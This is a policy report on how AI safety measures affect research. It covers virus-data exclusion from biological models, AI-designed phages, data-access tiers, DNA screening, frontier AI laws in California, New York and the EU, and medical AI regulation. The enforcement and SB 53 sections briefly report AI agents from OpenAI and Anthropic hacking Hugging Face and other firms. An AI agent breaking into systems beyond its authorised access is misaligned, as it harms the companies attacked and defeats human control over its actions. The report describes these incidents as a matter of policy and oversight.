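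Vaccines against viruses, antiviral drugs and outbreak forecasts depend on virus data, as does some work on viruses that nobody considers a threat. The Evo 2 team's rule excludes adeno-associated virus, the gene-therapy carrier on which Anthropic tested its models, along with Ebola, because it infects humans. The rule also excludes viruses that infect crops and insects. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that this "safety-driven blind spot" has left virologists without powerful models suited to their field. The paper also blames technical problems, including the scarcity of viral data in general-purpose models.

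They responded by building LucaVirus, which they trained on 15.7 million viral sequences. It finds unknown viruses in environmental samples, helps work out what viral proteins do, predicts how viruses will evolve and picks out promising antibodies against new viruses. It identified the protein-coding parts of genomes with 94% accuracy, compared with 74% for a smaller version of Evo 2. Its developers built it to analyze sequences rather than write them, partly for biosecurity reasons. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale*, which presents models trained partly on human pathogens, similarly argues that analysis-only models carry much less risk than models like Evo.

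Virologists also had older tools, such as ESM-2. *Pathogen genomic surveillance and the AI revolution* describes two projects that combined ESM-2 with data on circulating strains of the COVID-19 virus to predict how the virus would evolve. LucaVirus was only as good as a large version of ESM-2 at recognizing two proteins typical of RNA viruses, although it needed less than a third of the computing power.

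These substitutes limit the delay caused by leaving out virus data. Evo 2 appeared in February 2025 and the LucaVirus paper in June 2026, so a virologist who wanted a large model for analyzing viruses waited 16 months at most, and much less if ESM-2 was good enough. Researchers who want to design new viral proteins, such as a better gene-therapy shell, may still be waiting, because LucaVirus is not a substitute for that purpose. To show that patients have lost out, critics would need to identify a vaccine or treatment delayed by the lack of such a model.

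The exclusion may also have saved other researchers time. The Evo 2 team released the model, its code and its training data for anyone to use, and *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the version published in Nature, still describes the model as fully open. If the team had included human viruses, it might have restricted access to the whole model, and cancer geneticists would have had to apply to use it, as biologists now do for Mythos.

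### Sixteen working phages

In August 2026, a team led by Brian Hie of Stanford and the Arc Institute reported in Science that AI had designed complete, working virus genomes. The researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor, Evo 1. Their template was ΦX174, a phage that infects the gut bacterium *E. coli*. ΦX174 has only about 5,400 letters of DNA and 11 genes, and it is extremely well studied.

The team generated thousands of candidate genomes and picked nearly 300. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reported that the team built 285 of them and that 16, about 6%, produced phages that could reproduce and kill bacteria. Some of these killed bacteria better than ΦX174 in direct competition. A mixture of the new phages also worked against *E. coli* that had become resistant to ΦX174. In Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, Hie explains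 that bacteria would find it harder to develop resistance to several different phages at once. Drug-resistant infections kill more than 35,000 people a year in the United States, so a reliable way to produce such mixtures could be valuable.

None of this work required getting around the data exclusion, because the Evo models' training data had always included phages. The exclusion therefore seems not to have hindered phage therapy. It may also have made the project easier to defend, since the team could point out that its models weren't trained on viruses that infect people.

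Experts disagreed about how worrying the result was. Oliver Crook of Oxford said in Xinhua's *美国科学家用AI设计出新病毒* (2026) that the designs were on the whole very similar to natural viruses, and that only further experiments could show whether the method would succeed as often with other kinds of virus. Huxiu's *AI设计出了新病毒，世界离“生化危机”还有多远？* (2026) reports that the new phages shared 93.2% to 98.8% of their sequence with their nearest natural relatives. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, written by vaccine engineers, emphasizes that the study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus.

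Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University were more concerned about what comes next. In a commentary published alongside the study, they said the exclusion of human viruses was "commendable" but not enough. They wanted scientists to avoid developing any virus that might cause disease, and governments to pass stronger laws.

One reason for their caution is that other people can partly restore the knowledge that a developer excludes. Inglesby and Hanke say nobody yet knows how easily or how fully. If restoring it is easy, excluding the data takes a ready-made tool away from honest virologists and barely slows a skilled attacker. Virologists with enough time and money could restore the knowledge too, which would reduce their loss.

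### The Biosecurity Data Levels proposal

If one developer excludes virus data, others can still train on it. Bloomfield and colleagues want to control the most dangerous data before it reaches AI developers. More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls at a conference marking the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where scientists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering.

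The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). Its authors present the categories as preliminary.

| Level | Data covered | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users with managed access, whose activity the provider logs and monitors |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Users with an accredited identity and a hardware security key |
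| BDL-3 | Data on how viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Users with approval for a specific purpose, in a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than natural strains | Users who pass advance screening, in a secure environment with the tightest monitoring |

In a secure environment, researchers send their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. OpenSAFELY, which researchers use to study English medical records, already works like this. But health researchers have rarely needed to train large AI models in such systems, and doing so would take far more computing power.

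The rules would cover only newly created data and would be lifted for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, a co-author of the proposal, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data where downloads are untraceable. She also said that developers have no expert guidance on which data is dangerous, so they have to guess. Better guidance might persuade some of them to exclude less data and keep harmless viruses, such as those used to deliver gene therapy.

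### How small is the controlled share?

Bloomfield and colleagues say that the "vast majority" of biological data would stay in BDL-0, with no restrictions, but they give no percentage. A rough comparison supports their claim. LucaVirus's training set covers most known viruses and contains 25.4 billion units of sequence, while Evo 2's contains 8.8 trillion letters of DNA, almost 350 times as much. The units differ slightly, but known viruses probably make up well under 1% of sequence data. Viruses that infect humans are a small fraction of that, and account for only 0.2% of the viruses used to train *Protein Set Transformer*, another virology model.

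That is a tiny share of biology but most of what some virologists work with. A plant scientist who sequences a new tomato virus would produce BDL-1 data, and so would a hospital that sequences this winter's influenza. The two highest levels are much narrower and easier to defend, because they cover experiments that measure or increase a virus's danger to people. The case for BDL-1 is the weakest, because it would affect the most routine work and large amounts of similar data are already public. But Bloomfield and colleagues admit that some models predict how well viruses function from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, ordinary sequences will matter more for safety than the proposal assumes.

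Slow approval could do more harm than the restrictions themselves. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already uses committees to control access to human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that these committees can take months to decide, that scientists find some decisions arbitrary, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. They therefore want guaranteed deadlines and an independent appeal. Without those safeguards, a virologist could easily lose more time to data controls than most biologists have lost to Fable's classifiers.

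Outbreaks are the hardest case. Scientists published the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on January 11, 2020, almost three weeks before the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, and vaccine designers started work within days. Under BDL-1, they could have used the genome only through managed access, and even a few days' wait for an account would have mattered. An exemption would have to start automatically, as soon as someone reported a suspicious new cluster of cases, because one that began only with an official declaration would have come too late for these designers.

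Laboratories in poorer countries have further reasons to worry. Secure environments are expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared one that small laboratories can use, but its users might still have to pay fees. A team in Dakar might then depend on an American system to study a virus circulating in Senegal, or go without. The vaccine engineers writing for Gavi warn that countries already differ greatly in how well they can respond to biological threats. The gap would widen if access depended on institutional credentials that only rich countries can easily provide.

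Controls could also make some research easier. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, argues that American biological data sits in separate systems that work poorly together, and that a managed-access framework could help fix this. Bloomfield and colleagues also expect common standards to improve the quality of training data. Whether honest researchers gained or lost time would depend heavily on how well governments funded and ran the system.

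The effect of data controls on beneficial research would also depend on how much data they covered. Jaime Yassif of NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says it is unclear whether controls on human pathogen data would be enough or would have to extend to other biological data. The US National Academies prefer to avoid blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) describes their alternative, in which specific developments would trigger a response. This would spare researchers unnecessary rules, but the response could come too late for data, which nobody can recall once people have copied it.

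Even strict rules on shared data would not cover data that governments and companies keep private. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a July 2026 commentary, points out that secret datasets make it hard for outsiders to judge what a model can do. A state weapons program could train a model on data from its own experiments without applying to anyone for access.

### Checking users and checking DNA orders

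Governments and developers could instead control access to the tools, much as AI companies vet biologists who want their strongest general models. Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello proposed this in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, a January 2026 report for NTI's biology program. Under their proposal, riskier tools would have stricter checks. A harmless protein predictor could stay open to everyone, while a tool for redesigning human viruses would require vetting.

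This is better for virologists than data exclusion, because those who pass the vetting get a tool that works. It could be worse for everyone else, because scientists can now download most leading biological tools, run them on their own computers and adapt them, and they would lose this if developers had to keep control of the models. Laboratories that can't meet requirements like OpenAI's for GPT-Rosalind, which include a secure computing environment, would probably struggle to qualify. Vetting would also be hard to enforce, since many research groups in many countries build these tools, and Halstead notes that they can do so fairly cheaply.

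DNA orders are screened later, when someone wants to make a design into physical DNA. Most laboratories buy DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Researchers who only analyze genomes on a computer don't go through this check. Phage designers do, but their orders should look harmless because ΦX174 and its relatives don't infect people. Most false alarms would involve vaccine developers and virologists who order pieces of dangerous viruses for good reasons, and they would usually lose only the time it takes to explain an order.

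Screening therefore seems to burden honest researchers less than the other available limits. It also protects against people who plan an attack without AI. But some companies don't screen, and an attacker can look for one of them. Software that searches for similarity to known pathogens may also miss a new design that works the same way as one of those pathogens. Developers of screening systems are trying to predict what a sequence would do, which could catch more dangerous orders but might also stop more harmless ones.

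### What is law and what is voluntary

No law required the developers of Evo 2 or ESM3-open to exclude virus data. President Biden's 2023 executive order came closest to regulating such models, with a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ computing operations for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 used more than 20 times that amount, but it was released a few weeks after the order was repealed. The order would not have required Evo 2's developers to remove any data, and they had already excluded the same viruses from Evo 1.

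There were still few binding rules in 2026. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported in September that US officials still relied on voluntary consultations with AI companies to assess the risks of new models. The Biosecurity Data Levels and NTI's access tiers are only proposals. Soon after the EU passed its AI Act, Halstead concluded that the law did not cover specialized biological tools, though it could cover a general-purpose model with the same abilities.

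DNA screening has come closest to being compulsory. In 2024 the White House published screening guidelines for DNA companies and planned to require federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that followed them. Because this was a condition on grants, it did not cover privately funded laboratories. In August 2026 Inglesby and Hanke were still asking for screening to be required by law, and Huxiu reported that most countries did not require companies to check sequences or customers.

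Excluding virus data is voluntary, so developers who think the drawbacks are too great can include it, as Pan and colleagues did when they trained LucaVirus. That freedom limits how long virologists must wait for a useful model. It also means the Evo 2 team's caution protects the public only while other developers are equally careful.

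## Laws written against AI catastrophe in California, New York and the EU

Anthropic and the Evo 2 team limited their own models voluntarily and could change their minds, but laws leave companies less choice. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have written several laws to prevent the same kinds of disaster, and critics often blame such laws for delaying useful AI.

The laws now in force mainly require the largest developers to assess risks, publish their findings and report serious incidents. None requires a company to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. Companies that launched AI products late in Europe have mostly blamed privacy or competition law. But the EU has only just begun to enforce its rules, and in December 2026 California legislators introduced bills that would slow AI development.

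### The bill California rejected

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of at least $100 million. It would also have covered some versions of these models that another company had spent at least $10 million fine-tuning, or training further.

The bill would have required developers to build in a way to shut down their models, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists the shutdown requirement among the main complaints, along with new liability for harm and a requirement that cloud computing companies check who their customers are. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington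 think tank CSIS, even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

SB 1047 would have placed no duties on a hospital using a chatbot. A drug company renting enough computing power to train a covered model would have had to identify itself. The bill could still have delayed beneficial uses of AI, because either organization could have lost access to a useful model if the model's developer judged the risk of release, or of a lawsuit, too high.

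### What California and New York enacted

In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a model that evades human control.

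Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model. They can publish it on the day of release, and the documents they already issue with new models can serve as the report. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as a model's intended uses.

New York's RAISE Act was much stricter before it was amended. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to amend it, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the original banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required annual outside audits and allowed fines of up to $30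 million. The amended version drops the ban and the audits, cuts the largest fine to $3 million and copies most of its definitions from California's law. It applies from January 1, 2027.

New York added one requirement that could in principle stop a release. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee towards the regulator's costs. The statement covers details such as the company's names, addresses and owners. It is valid for up to two years, so a company can file it long before a launch.

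### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold, presuming that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The European Commission can also designate smaller models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties are only partly aimed at catastrophe, because the EU also counts large-scale manipulation and violations of rights as systemic risks.

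| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | Applies since January 1, 2026 | Applies from January 1, 2027 | Apply since August 2, 2025, with fines since August 2, 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations, or designation |
| Revenue threshold for full duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | None |
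| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the EU's voluntary code |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a release | Ban on unreasonably risky releases | None | Only if the developer has not filed its statement | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

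The American fines are too small to make a company hold back a valuable product. Even the smallest developers subject to the full duties, with $500 million in annual revenue, take in more than $1 million a day. The EU's maximum fine is about 11 days of worldwide revenue, which gives companies a much stronger reason to be careful.

The laws affect few companies. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI, cited by CSIS, listed only three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, from xAI and OpenAI, and around fifteen more above 10²⁵. These counts rely on outside estimates because developers rarely publish how much computation they use.

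### Hospitals, drug companies and climate start-ups

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's systemic-risk rules all regulate model developers. They place no duties on a hospital that uses a frontier model, a drug company that pays for access to one or a climate start-up that builds an app on one. The EU's separate high-risk rules can apply to medical AI, but those are ordinary product rules. The EU also helps companies that build on these models by requiring developers to tell them what the models can and can't do.

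Most specialized scientific models are also exempt. Training Evo 2 took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fiftieth of the threshold in California and New York and a fifth of the European one. A much larger protein or weather model would still fall outside the state laws, which cover only models designed for general use.

Two cases raise more concern. The first is a drug company that fine-tunes a frontier model on its own laboratory data. The state laws count the computing power used in both the original training and any fine-tuning, and Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the laws cover them. SB 53's definition refers to a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power, which suggests that light fine-tuning doesn't count. But a large drugmaker easily passes the revenue threshold, so its lawyers might want that confirmed before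 a project starts, which could discourage such projects. The EU's guidelines are clearer. A company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computing power, and then only for its modification.

The second case is a company that trains its own language model. The EU's basic duties for general-purpose models, which include technical documentation and a copyright policy, start at around 10²³ operations used in training. A medical start-up could reach that threshold with a fairly small model. These duties have little to do with catastrophe, but they might be a noticeable burden for a small company.

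Of these laws, the EU's is the most likely to delay the models that these organizations rely on. The EU can intervene after a release, so a developer that expected this might launch there later. California's SB 53 has no waiting period, and New York's filing is simple.

### What compliance costs

Firm figures for what these laws cost frontier developers are hard to find, but a generous guess gives a sense of scale. If a company employed 50 people solely to comply, at $400,000 a year each, it would spend $20 million a year. That would be 4% of revenue for the smallest company with full duties under SB 53. It would also be a fifth of the $100 million that a model had to cost before SB 1047 covered it, and a company can spread the work over several models.

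The extra cost is probably much lower, because the largest developers were already doing most of this work. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. If a company wrote safety reports before 2026, only its additional spending on them is due to the California law.

The time companies spend on compliance matters more here than the money. A risk assessment delays a launch only if it is the last task left to finish, and then perhaps by days or weeks. Illinois will add more work under a law modelled on California's and New York's, which its governor signed in July, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) says the law is the first to require outside audits, which start in 2028. Auditors will check once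 a year whether companies follow their own safety plans, so a release won't have to wait for an audit.

### Late launches in Europe

Europeans have often waited longer than Americans for new AI products. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and found that at least 11% came later than in the US or not at all. Most releases arrived on time, but the best-known delays show which laws the companies were worried about.

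| Product | What happened in the EU | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | About four months late | Privacy: Ireland's data regulator wanted more information |
| Meta's AI assistant | 18 months late | Privacy: the Irish regulator objected to training on Europeans' posts |
| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | About five months late | Competition law |
| Meta's multimodal Llama, 2024 | Withheld | "Unpredictable" regulation, during a campaign against privacy rules |
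| ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, 2024 | Weeks behind the UK | The AI Act, reportedly its ban on inferring emotions |
| Google's AI Overviews | Nine months late, at first in only eight countries | Regulation in general |
| Meta's Llama 4, 2025 | Withheld at launch | Regulation in general |

TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* collected several of these cases. Apple gave the most specific reason. DW reported its claim that the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes large platforms work with rivals' products, could force it to weaken users' privacy and security. A year later, Apple (2025) was still blaming that law for changes to its European products. Meta blamed the European regulatory environment as a whole when it withheld its new Llama model, which could process images and video as well as text. CEPA reported that Meta had also drafted an open letter, signed by more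 than 50 companies, calling for changes to the EU's main privacy law.

OpenAI's voice feature is the only case in the table that reports linked to a specific part of the AI Act, the ban on inferring emotions, which has nothing to do with catastrophe. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) pointed out that the ban applies only in workplaces and schools, so its connection to the voice feature was unclear. OpenAI announced the European launch later that month. The ban probably didn't forbid the product, so the episode looks like a brief chilling effect.

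All the launches in the table came before the EU's systemic-risk duties began to apply in August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market by then into compliance, so Meta could have released Llama 4 in Europe in April 2025 and had more than two years to comply. Meta may have held the model back because it disliked duties that had not yet taken effect, but its earlier disputes over privacy are at least as good an explanation.

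An opinion article from Euronews (2025) argued that regulation is "increasingly one of the main drivers" of late European launches, and named competition and privacy law as the chief obstacles. It accepted that some delays have other causes. Meta's personal assistant Muse is a more recent test because it launched after the systemic-risk duties took effect. *Meta's New Muse AI Agent is Now Available in the EU* (Giret, 2026) reported that Muse reached the EU in December 2026, about three months after its US debut. Regulation, translation or a choice to launch first in Meta's home market could explain the gap.

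Even a proven delay to one of these products would be weak evidence of delays in medicine or work on climate change. Most of them are consumer features, such as AI Overviews, and patients weren't harmed by its arriving in Germany nine months late. Llama is the exception because anyone can download it, so a hospital could run it on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. European hospitals would be worse off if they lost access to the best downloadable models, although other developers also offer them.

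The EU's first serious enforcement of its AI Act may produce better evidence of whether such laws delay AI. Agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and three other firms, and in October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the resulting inquiry. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). By early December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, and Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month. If the Commission restricted a model, or a company withheld one to avoid a fine, a law aimed partly at preventing catastrophe would clearly have delayed AI.

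### Fifty states, one standard

Critics of state laws have a good argument against each state writing its own AI rules. A company that sells software nationwide can't easily offer a different model in each state, so the strictest large state may end up setting the rules for all of them. A Cato Institute paper on state and local AI rules calls this the "Sacramento Effect". Fifty differing laws could also create more paperwork than a small developer can handle, even if each law were sensible on its own.

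The Trump administration has used this argument to try to override state laws. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order warned of "50 discordant" state standards. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a national law that would displace state standards. Congress had dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, and by December 2026 it hadn't agreed on a replacement.

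California, New York and Illinois use the same computing and revenue thresholds for frontier models and nearly the same definition of catastrophe, so the feared patchwork of state laws has not appeared. The three laws differ on matters such as audits, fees and whether a company has 72 hours or 15 days to report an incident. A developer can satisfy all three by following the strictest version of each rule, and KPMG suggests that the laws could become a national standard in practice. Michigan is considering a bill with much lower spending thresholds, so this agreement may not last. Anyone who wants to override these laws because they delay AI should be able to name a model they delayed. American authorities have taken only one frontier model offline, Fable 5, and they did so through a federal export order.

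### Open models, falling thresholds and large firms

The complaint about open models was strongest against SB 1047. A developer can't control what people do with a model they have downloaded, but under SB 1047 it might still have been liable for some of the results. A cautious company might have kept its models closed, depriving universities and hospitals of a tool they could inspect and adapt. SB 53 and the RAISE Act create no such liability. The worry remains reasonable in the EU. It exempts open models from some of its basic duties, but PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* notes that the exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk.

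Critics also expect thresholds to fall until they cover ordinary companies, and there is some support for this. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a federal law that would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the level in SB 53, and that could eventually give an agency power to block dangerous releases. Even a fixed threshold will cover more models as computing gets cheaper. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions. Still, a lower computing threshold need not affect small firms. Anthropic's proposal would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. New York's legislators narrowed their bill by removing a provision aimed at cheaper models that learn from larger ones.

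That complaint is in tension with the claim that safety laws protect large companies from competition. Compliance is easier for a company with a big legal department, and Anthropic supported SB 53 while several business groups opposed it, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. One would expect this if established developers wanted to burden their rivals. But SB 53 places its heaviest duties on established developers and largely spares the start-ups that might challenge them. The drawback of this exemption is that a small company can also build a dangerous model. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned that computing thresholds could both catch harmless systems and miss smaller risky ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*.

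Some free-market think tanks that usually favor light regulation are comfortable with the narrow approach. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving room for experimentation and calls it a better first step than the "heavy-handed" SB 1047. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point".

### What critics predicted, and what followed

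In August 2024, OpenAI told Wiener that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li predicted that it would harm academic research and open models. But Newsom's main objection was that the bill could create "a false sense of security" by regulating only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

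Nobody can check the first two predictions directly, because the bill never took effect. The laws that followed had mild effects, but they left out the provisions that most alarmed the bill's opponents, so those effects don't prove the opponents wrong. They are still evidence against making the same prediction about every AI safety law. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months while SB 53 was in force. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes striking advances in mathematics and coding in the year after SB 53 passed. The law may have slowed progress slightly, but any slowdown was too small to see.

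So far, the clearer failure has been in protection. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to the OpenAI hack and that Wiener considers the narrowing of the law a mistake. The law may not have applied because, under its definitions, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and an AI agent can break into another company's computers without hurting anyone.

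Such incidents have made stricter laws more likely. On December 7, 2026, State Senator Josh Becker presented SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB* that the bill would limit the computing power companies can spend on AI research and make them wait before using new models for that research. It could eventually cap how fast models improve. Mowshowitz supports the bill and says it could "seriously slow down capabilities progress". Another bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium.

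If SB 27 passes in roughly its present form, critics will have a clear example of a law that slows frontier AI. Hospitals could keep using their current models but would probably wait longer for better ones.

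## Medical AI rules in Europe and the United States

Laws on frontier AI have little effect on a company that sells software for finding tumours on scans. The company has to satisfy medical device law, which governments wrote to keep faulty products away from patients. In Europe it will also have to meet the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Critics of regulation have stronger evidence than forecasts in this area, because companies report cancelled products and at least one research project has closed, but that evidence concerns ordinary product rules rather than measures aimed at preventing catastrophe.

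### How a diagnostic tool reaches European patients

In the EU, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, monitor or treat a medical condition. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers of most class I devices can declare compliance themselves. For higher classes, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that a government has designated to assess devices. The notified body checks the maker's technical documents, quality controls and clinical evidence. If it is satisfied, the maker can put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU.

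*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) explains that software informing a diagnosis or choice of treatment usually falls into class IIa or higher. Nearly every diagnostic AI tool therefore needs assessment by a notified body. A later update may count as a significant change and require a new assessment, so many companies freeze the AI once it is on sale, even though a frozen model can become less accurate as patients and clinical practice change.

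The 2017 law followed several scandals and had nothing to do with concern about AI catastrophe. In the best-known scandal, the company Poly Implant Prothèse made breast implants with silicone that was not medical grade, which put thousands of people at risk. *Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers* (Svempe, 2026) describes the stricter rules as the EU's response to the scandals.

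### The AI Act's extra duties, now due in 2028

The AI Act treats an AI tool as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside assessment under device law. This covers most medical AI on the market. About 75% of commercial AI devices are for radiology, and *Navigating the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act for Healthcare* reports that all but one of these are in class IIa or above. Makers of high-risk tools will have to meet requirements on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The notified body is supposed to check compliance with both laws in a single procedure.

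None of these duties has taken effect. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to August 2, 2028 for AI in medical devices, a year later than planned. High-risk systems in other areas, such as hiring, have until December 2, 2027. The technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the duties were both late. The Omnibus restates the AI Act's aims as protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and the risks it lists for high-risk systems include bias, inaccuracy and unpredictable behaviour. The duties are meant to prevent failures such as a skin-cancer app that works badly on dark skin.

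If a company lawfully sold even one unit of a product model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it makes a significant change to the design, when all of them apply. Hospitals therefore won't lose their existing tools in 2028, but a company may have a reason to keep selling an old version when a better one is ready.

MedTech Europe (2026), the device makers' trade association, wanted the AI requirements written into device law so that companies would have one set of rules. Makers of industrial machinery won a similar arrangement after pressure from Germany, but medical device makers did not. Instead, the Commission has until August 2027 to decide which AI Act duties it can limit because device law already gives equivalent protection. A separate reform of device law could still remove the overlap, and Taylor Wessing expects that to be the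 main forum for the dispute. Freyer and his co-authors, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, think the reform will probably pass in 2027 or 2028.

The most likely cause of serious delay is a shortage of assessors. HealthAI's *Turning the EU AI Act into action for health across Europe* counts 51 notified bodies under device law and calls them a bottleneck under the AI Act. They may need a new designation before they can assess AI devices. According to Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, governments might not be able to start designating them until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices, and Team-NB predicts a "failed implementation". The association would benefit from an easier process, but its timetable is plausible. If a tool were finished and lacked only its certificate, each month of waiting for assessment would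 delay its use by a month.

### The American route

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell. An FDA bulletin lists three routes to market, which are 510(k) clearance, De Novo requests and premarket approval. For a 510(k), a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. De Novo is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is the demanding route for the riskiest devices. Of the 1,247 AI devices counted in FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, 96% came through 510(k).

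The FDA's list of AI devices had grown to 1,614 entries by September 4, 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor that tracks the list. About three-quarters of the devices authorized by the end of 2025 were for radiology. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (The Medical Futurist, 2026) notes that none of the devices on the September list used generative AI. Counts of authorized devices therefore miss some of the most widely used medical AI. For example, 42% of American physicians reportedly use OpenEvidence, a generative AI tool that answers clinical questions.

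The FDA has also partly solved the problem of frozen software. A company can include a predetermined change control plan in its application, describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The AI Act allows such plans too, and the proposed reform would add them to European device law. However, the plans cover only changes that a company can foresee, and Freyer and colleagues warn, based on American experience, that their flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept.

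In *Regulatory Policy and the Acceleration of AI-Enabled Digital Health Innovation*, a conference abstract from November 2026, Shin tested whether FDA policy had sped up authorizations. Shin used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the months before a policy and checks whether the numbers jump or the trend steepens afterwards. The analysis covered 1,345 authorizations from 2016 to 2025 and looked for changes after January 2021, when the FDA published an action plan for AI devices, and after December 2024, when it issued final guidance on change control plans.

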